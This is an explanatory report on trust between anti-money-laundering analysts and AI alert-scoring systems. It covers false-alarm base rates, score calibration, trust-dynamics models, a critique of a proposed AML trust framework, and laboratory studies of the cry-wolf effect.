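# Trust between anti-money-laundering analysts and AI alert systems: how it responds to accuracy, false alarms and feedback

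## How banks score and review alerts, and what well-placed trust means

Anti-money-laundering (AML) monitoring means watching customers' transactions for signs that the money comes from crime. National laws, modelled on the standards of the intergovernmental Financial Action Task Force, require banks to do this and to report what looks suspicious. No bank has the staff to read every transaction, so software picks out activity that may need examination and sends an alert to a human analyst. Some banks add a second layer of software that gives each alert a score, a number used to rank the alert or decide whether a person sees it at all. The analyst then records a disposition, which is to close the alert, escalate it to a colleague, or report it to the authorities. In the United States, this report is called a suspicious activity report (SAR).

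Analysts cannot check most of what the software has done, so they have to trust it to some degree. Trust here means an analyst's expectation, without certainty, that the system will help find what the bank must report. This attitude is separate from behavior, since an analyst may have little trust in a system and still work through every alert because procedure requires it. Few studies have measured this trust among AML analysts, and most of the evidence comes from other people who work with alarms and automated advice.

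### From a transaction to a report

Suppose a bakery owner deposits $3,000 in cash ten times in fifteen days. Each deposit is well below the $10,000 above which US banks must report a cash transaction, but together they total $30,000. Splitting cash to stay under the reporting limit is called structuring. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, guidance for the examiners who inspect US banks, lists this pattern among those that a cash report can filter for.

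The rule that catches the deposits raises an alert if small cash deposits add up to more than a set amount within a set number of days. The bank picks the amount and the number of days, and FFIEC expects managers to be able to explain the choice. Other systems compare a customer with similar customers, or with the customer's own past activity. Alerts can also start with a teller who notices something odd, or with a police inquiry.

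At this point a bank may use a model to score the alerts. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (Eddin, Bono and colleagues, 2021) describes one from the software company Feedzai. Rules still raise the alerts, and the model then scores each one using the account's history and its links to other accounts.

If the bakery's alert stays in the queue, it goes to a Level 1 analyst, who gathers the basic facts and closes obvious false alarms. The analyst might close this one, for example, if the deposits follow the Christmas trade. Otherwise, a more experienced Level 2 investigator takes over. The consulting firm EY (2018) surveyed banks about their monitoring, mostly in their European operations, and found that 67% of investigators did the first review and only 22% did the second.

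FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020), a notice from the US Treasury bureau that receives suspicious activity reports (SARs), divides the process into six stages: running the monitoring system, reviewing alerts, turning the remaining alerts into cases, reviewing the cases, documenting decisions not to report, and filing reports. FinCEN estimated that deciding whether a new case merits a report takes 20 minutes on average, and that documenting a decision not to file takes 25. It also used an estimate from 13 banks, which filed SARs on 42% of the alerts that had become cases.

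A bank must file a suspicious activity report if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction over a certain size involves illegal activity or an attempt to evade the rules. NYU's *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators’ New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) explains that, under regulators' October 2025 guidance on structuring, a bank need not file without some reason to think the customer meant to avoid the cash report. The bakery's ten deposits alone are therefore not enough to require a report. The bank does not have to establish that a crime took place, which is a job for law enforcement. FFIEC calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment". The deadline runs from the point at which the bank's review finds the activity suspicious, not from the alert. The bank then has 30 days to file, or 60 if it can identify no suspect. After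 filing, the bank typically hears nothing more, according to the American Bankers Association.

### Four uses of a score

Using scores to order the queue requires the least trust. Analysts need to believe only that the alerts at the top are more likely to matter than those at the bottom. As long as staff get to the end of the queue, a person still reviews every alert, and a bad score only delays that review. If they never reach the bottom third, the bank has stopped examining those alerts without deciding to.

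With suppression, the bank makes that decision openly. Nobody reviews alerts that score below a cutoff, because the bank trusts that a low score means there is nothing suspicious. Much of this trust belongs to the managers who set the cutoff, since analysts can hardly form a view of alerts they never see. FFIEC tells examiners that a bank should not tailor the volume of alerts solely to its existing staff, so managers cannot simply raise the cutoff until the remaining alerts match the staff available. The practice was already attractive in 2018, when over two thirds of EY's respondents were investing, or planning to invest, in extra analytics that score alerts or close them automatically.

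Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use "compliance" for acting when a system raises an alarm and "reliance" for holding back when it doesn't. In a bank, compliance is a department, so "response to alerts" and "reliance on silence" are less confusing names. Reliance on silence includes holding back when the system gives a low score, as well as when it raises no alert.

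A score can also come with a recommended disposition, "close" or "escalate". The analyst then has to decide whether to trust the recommendation for this bakery. A good record over thousands of alerts is only partial evidence, because the model may rank alerts well on average but have no information about the bakery's Christmas trade.

Products of 2026 do more of the analyst's work. The Paypers (2026), a payments news outlet, reports that the banking-software company FIS is selling an AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude models, that gathers the evidence on an alert, summarises it and recommends an outcome with reasons. An analyst must confirm before any case closes, and each statement links to the record behind it. These links help analysts check what the agent wrote but are much less help in finding what it left out, so an analyst who no longer gathers the evidence has to trust that the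 agent gathered enough.

Amalgamated Bank, which helped design the agent, expects it to cut Level 2 investigation time by about 98%, a projection rather than a measurement from live use. According to the same report, analysts spend 40 to 60% of investigation time assembling data. If both figures are right, eliminating that work would save at most 60%, and the rest of the saving would have to come from the time analysts spend thinking about the case.

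### Why most alerts are false

A hypothetical bank monitors 1,000,000 customer-months (a customer-month is one customer watched for one month). In 1,000 of them, a competent analyst with all the facts would find something to report. The bank's alert system flags 80% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the other 999,000.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
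| Not suspicious | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,780 | 979,220 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 20,780 alerts, 800 are true, or about 3.8% (one in 26). This share is low even though the system flags 80% of suspicious customer-months and only 2% of innocent ones. Innocent customer-months outnumber suspicious ones by 999 to 1, so even a 2% error rate produces 19,980 false alerts.

In general, if *p* is the share of customer-months that are suspicious, *d* the share of those that the system detects, and *f* the share of innocent ones that it flags, then

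share of alerts that are true = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Raising the detection rate *d* to 99% increases the share of true alerts only from 3.8% to 4.7%. Halving *f* to 1% instead increases it to 7.4%. Increasing *p* has the largest effect. If the same system monitors a group of customers ten times as likely to be suspicious, 29% of its alerts are true.

Two quantities in the example have nearly the same name. Statisticians use "false-positive rate" for *f*, the share of innocent customer-months that trigger an alert, here 2%. People in banking usually use the term for the share of alerts that turn out not to be suspicious, here 96.2%, which is better called the false-positive share. Anyone who takes a "95% false-positive rate" in the statistical sense will think the system flags nearly every innocent customer. Even specialists can easily confuse the two. Eddin and colleagues use "false-positive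 rate" for the 95 to 98% of alerts that are reportedly false and, a few pages later, for the 20% of false alerts that their own model lets through.

### Where the 90 to 95% figure comes from

Much of the writing about AML alerts includes the claim that 90 to 95% of them are false. The Paypers attributes this figure to Datos Insights and dates it to 2023, but the range is much older. Furst (2017) credited it to a report by the accounting and consulting firm PwC in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on the site of the software vendor DataVisor. Furst does not explain whose alerts PwC counted or what made an alert false.

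A similar figure was circulating by 2010. ACAMS's *The Effectiveness of Transaction Monitoring* (2010), a survey by an association of AML specialists, found that fewer than 10% of alerts typically led to an investigation. That means over 90% did not, but this differs from the share of alerts that were false, since an investigation may well end without a report. The precise range is poorly supported because it comes from a consultancy's estimate, repeated by firms selling to banks that are tired of false alarms.

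Other estimates vary around that figure. McKinsey's *The investigator-centered approach to financial crime* (2020) puts the share of false alerts at more than 90% for most banks. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (Jensen and Iosifidis, 2023) cites a source for "over 98%". Redhead's *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (2021), based on 63 interviews and a review of published material, warns that the data are hard to collect and estimates that about 70 to 95% of alerts are false and 2 to 10% end in a report. At the low end of the first range, 30% of alerts are not false, but at most 10% lead to a report, so there must be a middle group that is neither reported nor clearly false. Whether these alerts count as false depends on the definition used.

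In EY's survey, 14% of retail banking alerts ended in a SAR and about 76% went no further than the first triage. The remaining tenth included that middle group, alerts that merited investigation but did not lead to a SAR, along with alerts caused by data errors. One figure represents the whole industry poorly, since the share of alerts ending in a SAR was 6% in corporate banking, 1% in wealth management and 0.2% in markets business, such as securities trading. Different values of *p* could produce this spread, though EY's respondents attributed much of it to rules that do not suit the markets business.

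The largest count comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a study by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group that wanted the reporting regime changed. The 19 participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 SARs, a ratio of 4%, which is close to the worked example. But as FinCEN noted when it used the study, the alerts were AML alerts only, while the SARs included fraud, so the true share for AML alerts may be lower. It may also be higher, because several alerts can feed one report. The evidence supports little more than the claim that most alerts at most banks are false, often more than nine in ten.

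### Why SAR yield does not measure truth

Nearly all of these figures rest on SAR yield, the share of examined alerts or cases that end in a SAR. Banks use it as a stand-in for accuracy because they have few other measures. It reflects how often the bank itself judges activity suspicious, and it can change even when the system's ability to find crime does not.

One way is a change in the bank's willingness to file. If the 13 banks in FinCEN's estimate had filed on 60% of their cases instead of 42%, their yield would have risen by more than two fifths on the same cases. Thomson Reuters describes institutions as already inclined to file rather than miss something, and warns that AI agents may increase the number of SARs without improving their quality.

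Yield also doesn't account for activity that nobody examined. Eddin and colleagues tested their model on about a year of alerted transfers at an undisclosed bank, where fewer than 3% of alerted accounts were suspicious. It removed 80% of the false alerts and kept over 90% of the true ones. "True" meant that a transaction had been part of a SAR, and the test could include only activity that the rules had already flagged. As a purely arithmetical illustration, if a model did the same to the 20,780 alerts above and kept exactly 90% of the true ones, it would leave 720 true alerts and 3,996 false ones. The yield would rise from 3.8% to 15.3%, and analysts would seem to be spending their time far better, but the number of suspicious customer-months that no analyst sees would rise from 200 to 280. The extra 80 would be among about 16,000 suppressed alerts, a rate of roughly one in 200, compared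 with one in 4,900 among customers who never triggered an alert.

Tracking what happens to SARs after filing does not fix the measure. Among the Bank Policy Institute's members that kept track, a median of 4% of SARs drew a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement, and McKinsey estimates that nobody acts on 80 to 90% of SARs. The rest were not necessarily mistakes. An investigator can read and use a SAR without contacting the bank, and the ABA Banking Journal reports that over 87% of the investigations that US tax investigators recommended for prosecution over two years had a related filing from a financial institution. That high share is compatible with the low follow-up rates because institutions file 4.7 million SARs a year and prosecutors bring far fewer cases. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* complains that the people who judge SARs look mostly at whether the narrative is clear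 and the boxes are properly ticked on the day of filing, and not at whether the report helped anyone.

### Calibrated trust and calibrated scores

Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs, both overall and on the kind of case at hand. In the worked example, an analyst who expects about one alert in 26 to be worth reporting has calibrated trust. One who expects one in three over-trusts the alerts, and one who expects one in several hundred under-trusts them and will probably skim them. The customer is innocent in 99.98% of customer-months without an alert, so an analyst is right to be nearly certain about any one of them. But an analyst who believes the system misses nothing over-trusts it, because it misses 200 cases. The same analyst can easily dismiss the alerts and also be sure that every customer without one is innocent.

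The words "on the kind of case at hand" matter because averages can hide large differences between groups of customers. If an analyst learns from ordinary retail customers that one alert in 26 is real, and then moves to a riskier group in which 29% are real, the trust that suited the first group will be far too low for the second.

Two analysts with the same calibrated trust in an alert system could still disagree about how much work an alert deserves. If each alert takes twenty minutes to review, 26 alerts take under nine hours and turn up one case to report. Whether that is a good use of a day depends on how serious it would be to miss that case.

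A score can also be calibrated, meaning that 30% of all alerts scored 0.3 turn out to be suspicious, and likewise for every other value. Jensen and Iosifidis treat the score as the probability that a transaction should be reported, and raise an alarm when it reaches a chosen threshold. A program that gave every alert in the example a score of 0.038 would be almost perfectly calibrated but would help no one. Squaring a well-calibrated score, so that 0.3 becomes 0.09, doesn't change the order of the queue, so an analyst who trusts only the order loses nothing. But anyone who reads 0.09 as a 9% chance is wrong by a factor of about three. Eddin and colleagues chose their model by how many true alerts it caught at a fixed rate of false ones. That measure depends only on the ranking, so a high result isn't evidence that the scores work as probabilities.

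Analysts can misplace their trust even when a score is well calibrated, since they may ignore it or treat anything above 0.5 as proof. The score is also calibrated only to the label the model learned from. If that label is "the bank filed a SAR", a calibrated score of 0.3 means a 30% chance that the bank would file one. An analyst who reads it as a 30% chance of money laundering is relying on the score to predict something it hasn't been tested against.

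## What theory predicts when analysts see false alarms but not misses

People learn how far to trust a machine largely by watching what it does, and AML analysts see only part of what their system does. They close false alerts every day but rarely find out about a customer the system should have flagged and didn't. Theories of trust in automation suggest how this should affect analysts' trust, but researchers developed them for pilots, plant operators and people who work with robots, so applying them to a bank takes some inference.

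### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Much of the field still builds on Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on why people rely on machines too much or too little. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and distinguish it from behavior, because workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill also affect what people do.

Calibration is the match between trust and performance, while resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. An analyst can be right about alerts on average and still have poor resolution, for example by thinking that an alert scored 0.02 is as likely to be real as one scored 0.40.

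They also ask how specific trust is. An analyst whose trust has high functional specificity judges the structuring rule that flagged the bakery separately from a rule about foreign transfers. Temporal specificity applies the same idea to time, so trust should change when the system does, for example after the bank retunes a rule. In experiments that Lee and See reviewed, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. People can evidently trust different functions to different degrees, at least when the functions are visibly separate.

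### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguish misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting it). Lee and See link over-trust to misuse and distrust to disuse. As an example of misuse, they describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For disuse, they cite operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. In a bank, an analyst disuses the system by closing an alert after a glance at the customer's name, and misuses it by assuming that a customer must be honest because no alert has ever come up.

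Parasuraman and Riley say that false alarms are a common cause of disuse. They attribute many false alarms to designers who weigh them against misses without considering how rare the event is. The hypothetical bank's alert system wrongly flags only 2% of innocent customer-months, which could easily seem good to a designer who overlooked how rare suspicious customer-months are.

They also use "abuse" for automation that designers and managers introduce without regard for its effect on human performance, leaving people with whatever work the machine doesn't do. A bank that installs monitoring software and then hires analysts to clear whatever alerts it produces fits this description fairly well. The distinction matters because telling analysts to pay more attention won't help much if the bank designed the job around large numbers of false alerts.

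### When an alert is worth reviewing

Whether neglecting an alert counts as disuse depends on what reviewing it is worth. Suppose that a review costs *C*, that missing a suspicious case costs *L*, and that the alert has a probability *p* of being suspicious. Leaving the alert alone then costs *pL* on average, so a review pays for itself when

*pL* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*L*.

If a review costs $50 and a miss costs $5,000 (both figures are only illustrations), the cutoff is 1%. An alert with a 3.8% chance of being true is well above that, and ignoring it costs about $192 on average, nearly four times the price of a review. For the whole hypothetical bank, reviewing all 20,780 alerts costs about $1.04 million and avoids $4 million in losses. A high share of false positives therefore isn't enough to justify ignoring alerts, because at these costs reviewing breaks even with 99 false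 alerts for every true one.

The calculation assumes that analysts recognise every true alert they review. If they recognise only a share *q*, the cutoff increases to *C*/(*qL*). With the same costs, careful reviews of alerts with a 3.8% chance of being true are worth doing as long as *q* stays above about 26%. Reviews could therefore be worthwhile even if analysts miss most true alerts, but not if they approve everything.

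*L* is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody can say with confidence what a typical miss costs. If it costs less than about $1,300, the 3.8% alerts aren't worth a $50 review. A miss may cost the bank nothing if the case never comes to light, or it may contribute to a very large fine. Much of the harm also falls on the victims of the underlying crime, so a bank that counts only its own losses will choose a smaller *L*, and therefore a higher cutoff, than the public would want. The legal duty to report suspicious activity doesn't depend on this calculation, so a bank can use the rule to help judge which alerts are worth reviewing, but not to excuse failing to file a report it should have filed.

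The same rule can justify relying on the absence of an alert. Among customer-months without an alert, about one in 4,900 is suspicious, so leaving one unreviewed costs about $1 on average. Reviewing all of them would cost $49 million to avoid $1 million in losses. The margin is narrower for alerts that a model like Feedzai's would suppress. About one in 200 of these was suspicious in the earlier illustration, so suppressing them loses an average of $25 per alert. Suppression saves money at these prices, but would not if a miss cost more than about $10,000.

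### How trust falls after repeated false alerts

Guo and Yang built a simple mathematical model of how a person's trust changes with each success or failure. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020), they treat trust as a number between 0 and 1 that depends on two running totals:

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed amount to *b*. The starting values of *a* and *b* represent the trust a person brings to the job. The amounts can differ, so a failure can count for more than a success, as it did for most of the people studied.

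In this example, whose values are invented, a new analyst starts with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, which gives a trust of 0.80. Each true alert adds 1 to *a*, each false alert adds 2 to *b*, and one alert in 20 is true.

| Alerts reviewed | True | False | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 1 | 19 | 9 | 40 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 5 | 95 | 13 | 192 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 58 | 1,902 | 0.03 |

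Most of the fall happens in the first 20 alerts, which could be a single day's work. After that, trust settles towards a fixed level. If *r* is the share of successes, and *s* and *f* are the amounts that a success and a failure add, this level is

*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*),

or about 0.026 here. The starting values have dropped out of the formula, so an enthusiastic analyst and a sceptical one should end up in the same place.

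The totals also make trust slow to recover. Suppose that after the first 100 alerts the bank installs a much better system, and 30 of the next 100 alerts are true. Then *a* rises to 43 and *b* to 332, so trust reaches only 0.11 because the totals still include the old system's record. Lee and See's temporal specificity would require a way to start a new count when the system changes. A bank could encourage analysts to do this by telling them what it has changed and how well the new version performs.

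Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people in a simulated surveillance task. Each person steered four drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' images, helped by an automatic detector that was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The researchers gave the model each person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, and it predicted the others with a typical error of 0.072 on a 0-to-1 scale. Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139.

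The model did not fit everyone. Some people's trust fluctuated far more than it predicted, and four participants reported very low trust almost throughout. The model also uses only the totals of successes and failures, so it predicts the same trust after five successes followed by 95 failures as after 95 failures followed by five successes. But Lee and See report that people who start with an unreliable system trust it less even after it improves.

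Several of the model's assumptions don't hold in a bank. Guo and Yang assume that the system's ability stays constant, that each result is either a success or a failure, and that the person learns the result immediately, and they list these assumptions as limitations. No participant worked with a detector that was right less than 70% of the time, so applying the model to alerts that are right 5% of the time goes far outside the data. The model is useful for working out whether trust should rise or fall, but not for predicting a particular analyst's trust.

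The analyst's starting trust of 0.80 was much too high, and the fall to 0.06 mostly reflects learning how rare true alerts are. If we read trust as the expected chance that an alert is true, which is not quite what a rating measures, then 0.06 is close to the real figure of 0.05. It is also well above the 1% cutoff, so the analyst still has good reason to review every alert. Long-run trust would fall below 1% only if a false alert weighed more than five times as much as a true one. The bank is worse off only if low trust leads to careless reviews, which the cutoff rule does not justify.

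Careless review would also produce evidence that seems to justify it. If the analyst starts to skim and wrongly closes three of the five true alerts in the first 100, each of those looks like another false alarm. *a* ends at 10 and *b* at 198, so trust falls to 0.048 instead of 0.063. Lee and See describe a similar loop for automation that people can switch off, where people who distrust the system stop using it and then have no chance to see it work. AML analysts are required to open their alerts, so they keep getting some evidence, but a hurried review provides worse evidence than a careful one.

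### Whether a false alarm is a failure of the score

The example counts every false alert as a failure, which is reasonable if each alert is meant as a judgment that the activity is suspicious. A score only estimates how likely that is. If a bank's model gives 100 alerts a score of 0.05 each and 95 turn out to be innocent, the scores were accurate, and an analyst who counts 95 failures is treating correct predictions as errors.

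When analysts use the score only to order the queue, an error means placing an innocent alert above a suspicious one. If one of ten alerts is suspicious, the best ranking puts it first and the worst puts it last. An analyst who works through all ten finds nine false alarms either way, so the count gives no information about the ranking, and with the starting values above, trust ends at 0.31 in both cases.

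To judge the ranking, the analyst has to compare results at different scores, for instance by checking whether the top tenth of the queue contains more true alerts than the bottom tenth. That takes a record of scores and dispositions over many alerts, which few people could remember unaided. Somebody also has to review the bottom of the queue. If the bank suppresses low-scoring alerts, analysts can still compare the high scores with one another but can't check whether the low scores were accurate.

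The appropriate level of trust therefore depends on what the analyst is trusting the system to do. In Guo and Yang's experiment, correct alarms and correct reports of no threat both counted as successes. By that measure, the hypothetical bank's system is right in 98% of customer-months, and long-run trust would be about 0.96 if a failure weighs twice as much as a success. If only alerts count, long-run trust would be about 0.02. Lee and See mention some evidence that trust falls rapidly once reliability drops below a certain level, which different studies put at 90, 70 and 60%. The bank's system is more reliable than all three levels if every customer-month counts but far less reliable if only alerts do, and the analyst sees only the evidence from alerts.

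### Who learns of each outcome

The numbers in this table come from the hypothetical bank.

| Outcome | Number | Who learns of it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alert | 800 | The analyst, who judges the activity suspicious. Investigators may later find a crime but seldom tell the bank | At the end of the review, though any proof of a crime comes much later, if at all |
| False alert | 19,980 | The analyst, who finds an innocent explanation | At the end of the review |
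| Miss | 200 | Perhaps the police, a supervisor or another bank. The analyst hears only if someone passes it on | Long afterwards, or never |
| Correct silence | 979,020 | Nobody, because nothing happens | Never |

Even when the system raises an alert, analysts mostly have only their own judgment of whether it was correct. An alert that someone wrongly closes looks the same in the records as a false one, unless the customer comes up again. Filing a report doesn't settle the matter either. The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute say banks seldom hear what became of their reports, though both groups represent banks, which have an interest in complaining about the lack of feedback. A follow-up request from law enforcement shows only that an investigator was interested, and the absence of one could have many explanations.

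Analysts do hear about some misses. A police inquiry or a teller's report about a customer who has never triggered an alert strongly suggests that the system missed something. These cases are a poor sample of all misses, since they include only those that somebody else noticed. Managers or the legal department may also learn of a miss without telling the analysts who treat the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong.

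### Falling trust in alerts and untested trust in silence

Theory predicts that trust in alerts will fall quickly while an analyst is new and then level off at a low value. Trust in silence will stay wherever it started, because analysts see no outcomes that would change it. In the model, silence adds nothing to *a* or *b* that the analyst can see, so an initial trust of 0.80 is still 0.80 after a year, even if the system has become much better or much worse at finding crime.

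Lee and See offer a reason why trust can survive without evidence. People base it partly on performance (what the system has done), but also on process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it to do). An analyst with no record of misses can still know that the bank paid a great deal for the software and that specialists tested it. In one experiment they describe, operators who had only read about a machine's purpose began with high trust in it. They also find that people monitor highly trusted automation less, so trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. Bank analysts who treat the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong are in a more extreme version of this position, since they have almost no way to check for misses.

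Alerts contain only weak, indirect evidence about misses. Suppose the hypothetical bank's system deteriorates and detects only 40% of suspicious customer-months instead of 80%. Misses triple from 200 to 600, while the share of true alerts falls from one in 26 to one in 51. An analyst who reviews 100 alerts a week would see about two true ones instead of four. The analyst could attribute the drop to a quiet week or to criminals moving to another bank.

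The prediction depends on analysts keeping their trust in alerts separate from their trust in silence. The experiments with independent controllers suggest that they could. But the same software produces both the alerts and the silence, so analysts might conclude from its many false alarms that it is generally unreliable, and trust its silence less too. That conclusion would often be mistaken, because a bank can usually reduce misses by accepting more false alarms. A system that produces many alerts may therefore miss less than one that produces few. Laboratory researchers have measured how false alarms and misses affect each kind of trust, mostly with students and simulated tasks.

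False alerts may also do less damage to trust when analysts can predict them. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable effects lowered trust more than a large, constant one, and that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance. An analyst who expects bakeries to trigger the structuring rule every December can probably accept those alerts more easily than alerts with no apparent cause. If the bank tells new analysts that about one alert in 26 will be real, they have less reason to feel let down by the other 25.

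### The Dynamic Trust Modulation framework

At least one group has proposed a theory of trust specifically for AML analysts. In *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI-Driven AML Systems*, Diaz, Alsadoon and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier work on AML treats trust, explainability and decision fatigue (the decline in people's judgment after they have made many decisions) separately, even though each affects the others. Their framework combines these three with the analyst's awareness of the wider situation, human oversight, feedback to the model and the demands of regulators, particularly AUSTRAC, the Australian financial-crime agency.

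Diaz and colleagues' account centers on a loop in which repeated false alerts reduce an analyst's trust, and the analyst may start to rush or ignore alerts. The analyst also records which alerts were false and why others deserved escalation. The bank uses these records to retrain the model or move its thresholds, and trust recovers as the alerts improve. Explanations of individual scores are supposed to help by letting analysts compare the reasons given for a score with their own judgment. Diaz and colleagues also describe giving corrections from confident analysts more weight in retraining, which would help only if those analysts are usually right.

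The fall in trust that the loop predicts agrees with Guo and Yang's model. The recovery is more doubtful, because the running totals in that model make trust slow to return even after a large improvement. Diaz and colleagues give no equations or rates, so their framework can't predict how many good alerts it takes to restore trust after a bad month. They call the framework conceptual and acknowledge that they have not tested it with primary data.

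They do suggest measurements for a future test, but several would be hard to interpret. They would measure trust by the percentage of alerts that analysts override or escalate, but an analyst who closes 96% of alerts may distrust the system or may have judged those alerts correctly. They would measure explainability by the average time an analyst takes to resolve an alert, which would fall if explanations were clearer but also if analysts had stopped reading them. A test would need some alerts with known answers, so that researchers could tell well-founded decisions from careless ones. The draft questionnaire is more direct, with questions on whether analysts trust the system to identify suspicious transactions and whether they rush when they know that most alerts are false.

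The paper's case studies can't replace a test. Diaz and colleagues cite secondary accounts rather than regulators' or court records, and their descriptions of some cases are inconsistent. They say Santander began using an outside company's AI monitoring in 2020, but they list a 2019 penalty in Norway among those it received despite that monitoring. They also say Commonwealth Bank of Australia failed to file more than 53,000 reports because analysts assumed the system was reliable. But these were threshold reports, which a bank must file whenever a cash transaction is large enough, so the failure is weak evidence about how analysts treat alerts.

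The Dutch bank Bunq won a ruling against its regulator in 2022. Diaz and colleagues report that the judges required the regulator to consider how well the bank's system performed, but still conclude that regulators won't accept even an accurate system unless it is explainable. They present IDB Bank in New York as a success, where new software reportedly cut manual work after an alert by 60%. They say that feedback improved trust there, but give no measurement of trust.

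The evidence from analysts themselves is no stronger. Diaz and colleagues quote "interviews", including one with an analyst who rushes after 20 false alerts in a row, but they don't say whom they interviewed or how. They also claim to have drawn on 61 sources but list only 36. Another set of responses comes from a study of cybersecurity analysts. The quotations are believable and match what the theory predicts, but they can't count as independent support for it.

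A more basic problem is that no step in the loop reveals misses. The loop begins with false alerts and ends when there are fewer of them, which a bank can achieve by suppressing more alerts. In the earlier illustration of suppression, long-run trust in alerts would rise from about 0.02 to 0.08 by Guo and Yang's formula, with the same weights as before. Misses would rise from 200 to 280, but the analysts would have no way of knowing. Retraining on their dispositions would not reveal those misses either, because analysts record dispositions only on alerts they see.

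## Laboratory experiments on false alarms, misses and trust

In a laboratory, researchers decide which alarms are false and which real problems the system misses, so they can count the misses that bank analysts never see and compare what people did with what they should have done. None of the experiments below involved AML analysts. Most participants were students who watched for faults in a simulated aircraft or factory while doing another task.

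### Responding to alarms that are often false

People who have heard many false alarms may respond to later alarms slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to a share of alarms roughly equal to the share that were true, which is called probability matching. The rest responded to all of the alarms or none.

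Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25 of 100 alarms are true and a person answers 25 at random, only about six of those 25 will be true. The person makes the right choice on about 62 alarms, but would be right on 75 by ignoring them all. If a miss is much worse than a wasted response, answering every alarm is better. At the hypothetical bank, analysts who matched would review about 800 of the 20,780 alerts and find 31 of the 800 true ones. Analysts have to open every alert, so they can't do this, but they could do something similar by reviewing a few alerts properly and skimming the rest.

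*System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) measured how quickly people reacted to warnings. According to a summary in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), people mostly responded at once when at least 39% of warnings were true but slowed down when only 25% were.

Manzey and colleagues tested lower rates of true alarms, down to 10%. In four experiments, 256 students ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. In every condition, the system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only how common faulty containers were, so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of a student's alarms were true.

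In the first experiment, students could not check whether an alarm was true. When 10% of alarms were true, students eventually responded to only about 16% of alarms. In the three groups where half or fewer were true, 16 of 35 students ignored more than 90% of alarms. This was sensible because the scoring penalised a miss and a wasted response equally.

The second experiment let students open an image that showed for certain whether the container was faulty. A check took about eight seconds and interrupted their other work. With this option, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Of the 32 students whose alarms were true 10 or 30% of the time, only two ended up ignoring more than half of them. Students with the least reliable alarms made the right decision on 98% of them, compared with 82% for students whose alarms were true 70% of the time and who accepted more of them without checking.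 Nearly doubling the time for a check changed little.

Adding another task made students' responses to alarms worse. When 10% of alarms were true, three of 12 students now ignored over 90% of alarms, although they could still check them. When 30% were true, checking remained the most common response.

Reviewing a bank alert involves checking it, so the later experiments are closer to an analyst's job than the first. They suggest that false alarms can make people careless when the workload is heavy, but need not do so on their own. But the students' check always gave the right answer, while an analyst who checks the bakery's deposits finds account records and perhaps a plausible explanation about Christmas trade, and still has to judge whether the deposits are suspicious.

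*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation, combined results from 22 publications in which people did two or more tasks at once. For every ten-point rise in the share of alarms that were true, the share that people acted on without checking rose by about seven points. The share they checked fell by about five points, though this estimate comes from only three publications. When people act on fewer alarms without checking, they may therefore be checking more of them rather than ignoring them.

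### Whether false alarms damage trust in silence

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms also make people rely less on a system's silence. They had 32 students track a moving target with a joystick while watching for faults on a gauge that was hard to read. Half of the 80 trials contained a fault. Some students had no aid, some had a perfect one, and the rest had one of two aids that were right 60% of the time:

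| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40 |

The students knew which kind of error to expect, and after each trial the screen flashed green or red to show whether they had responded correctly. False alarms slowed their reactions to true alarms. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to react, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect aid. Misses did not slow reactions, as students with the miss-prone aid took 0.37 seconds.

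The aid prone to false alarms never missed a fault, so students using it could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. Yet they tracked the target much worse than students with the perfect aid, even in trials with no fault and no alarm, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. The difference was nearly two standard deviations, though this is a rough estimate because each group had only eight students.

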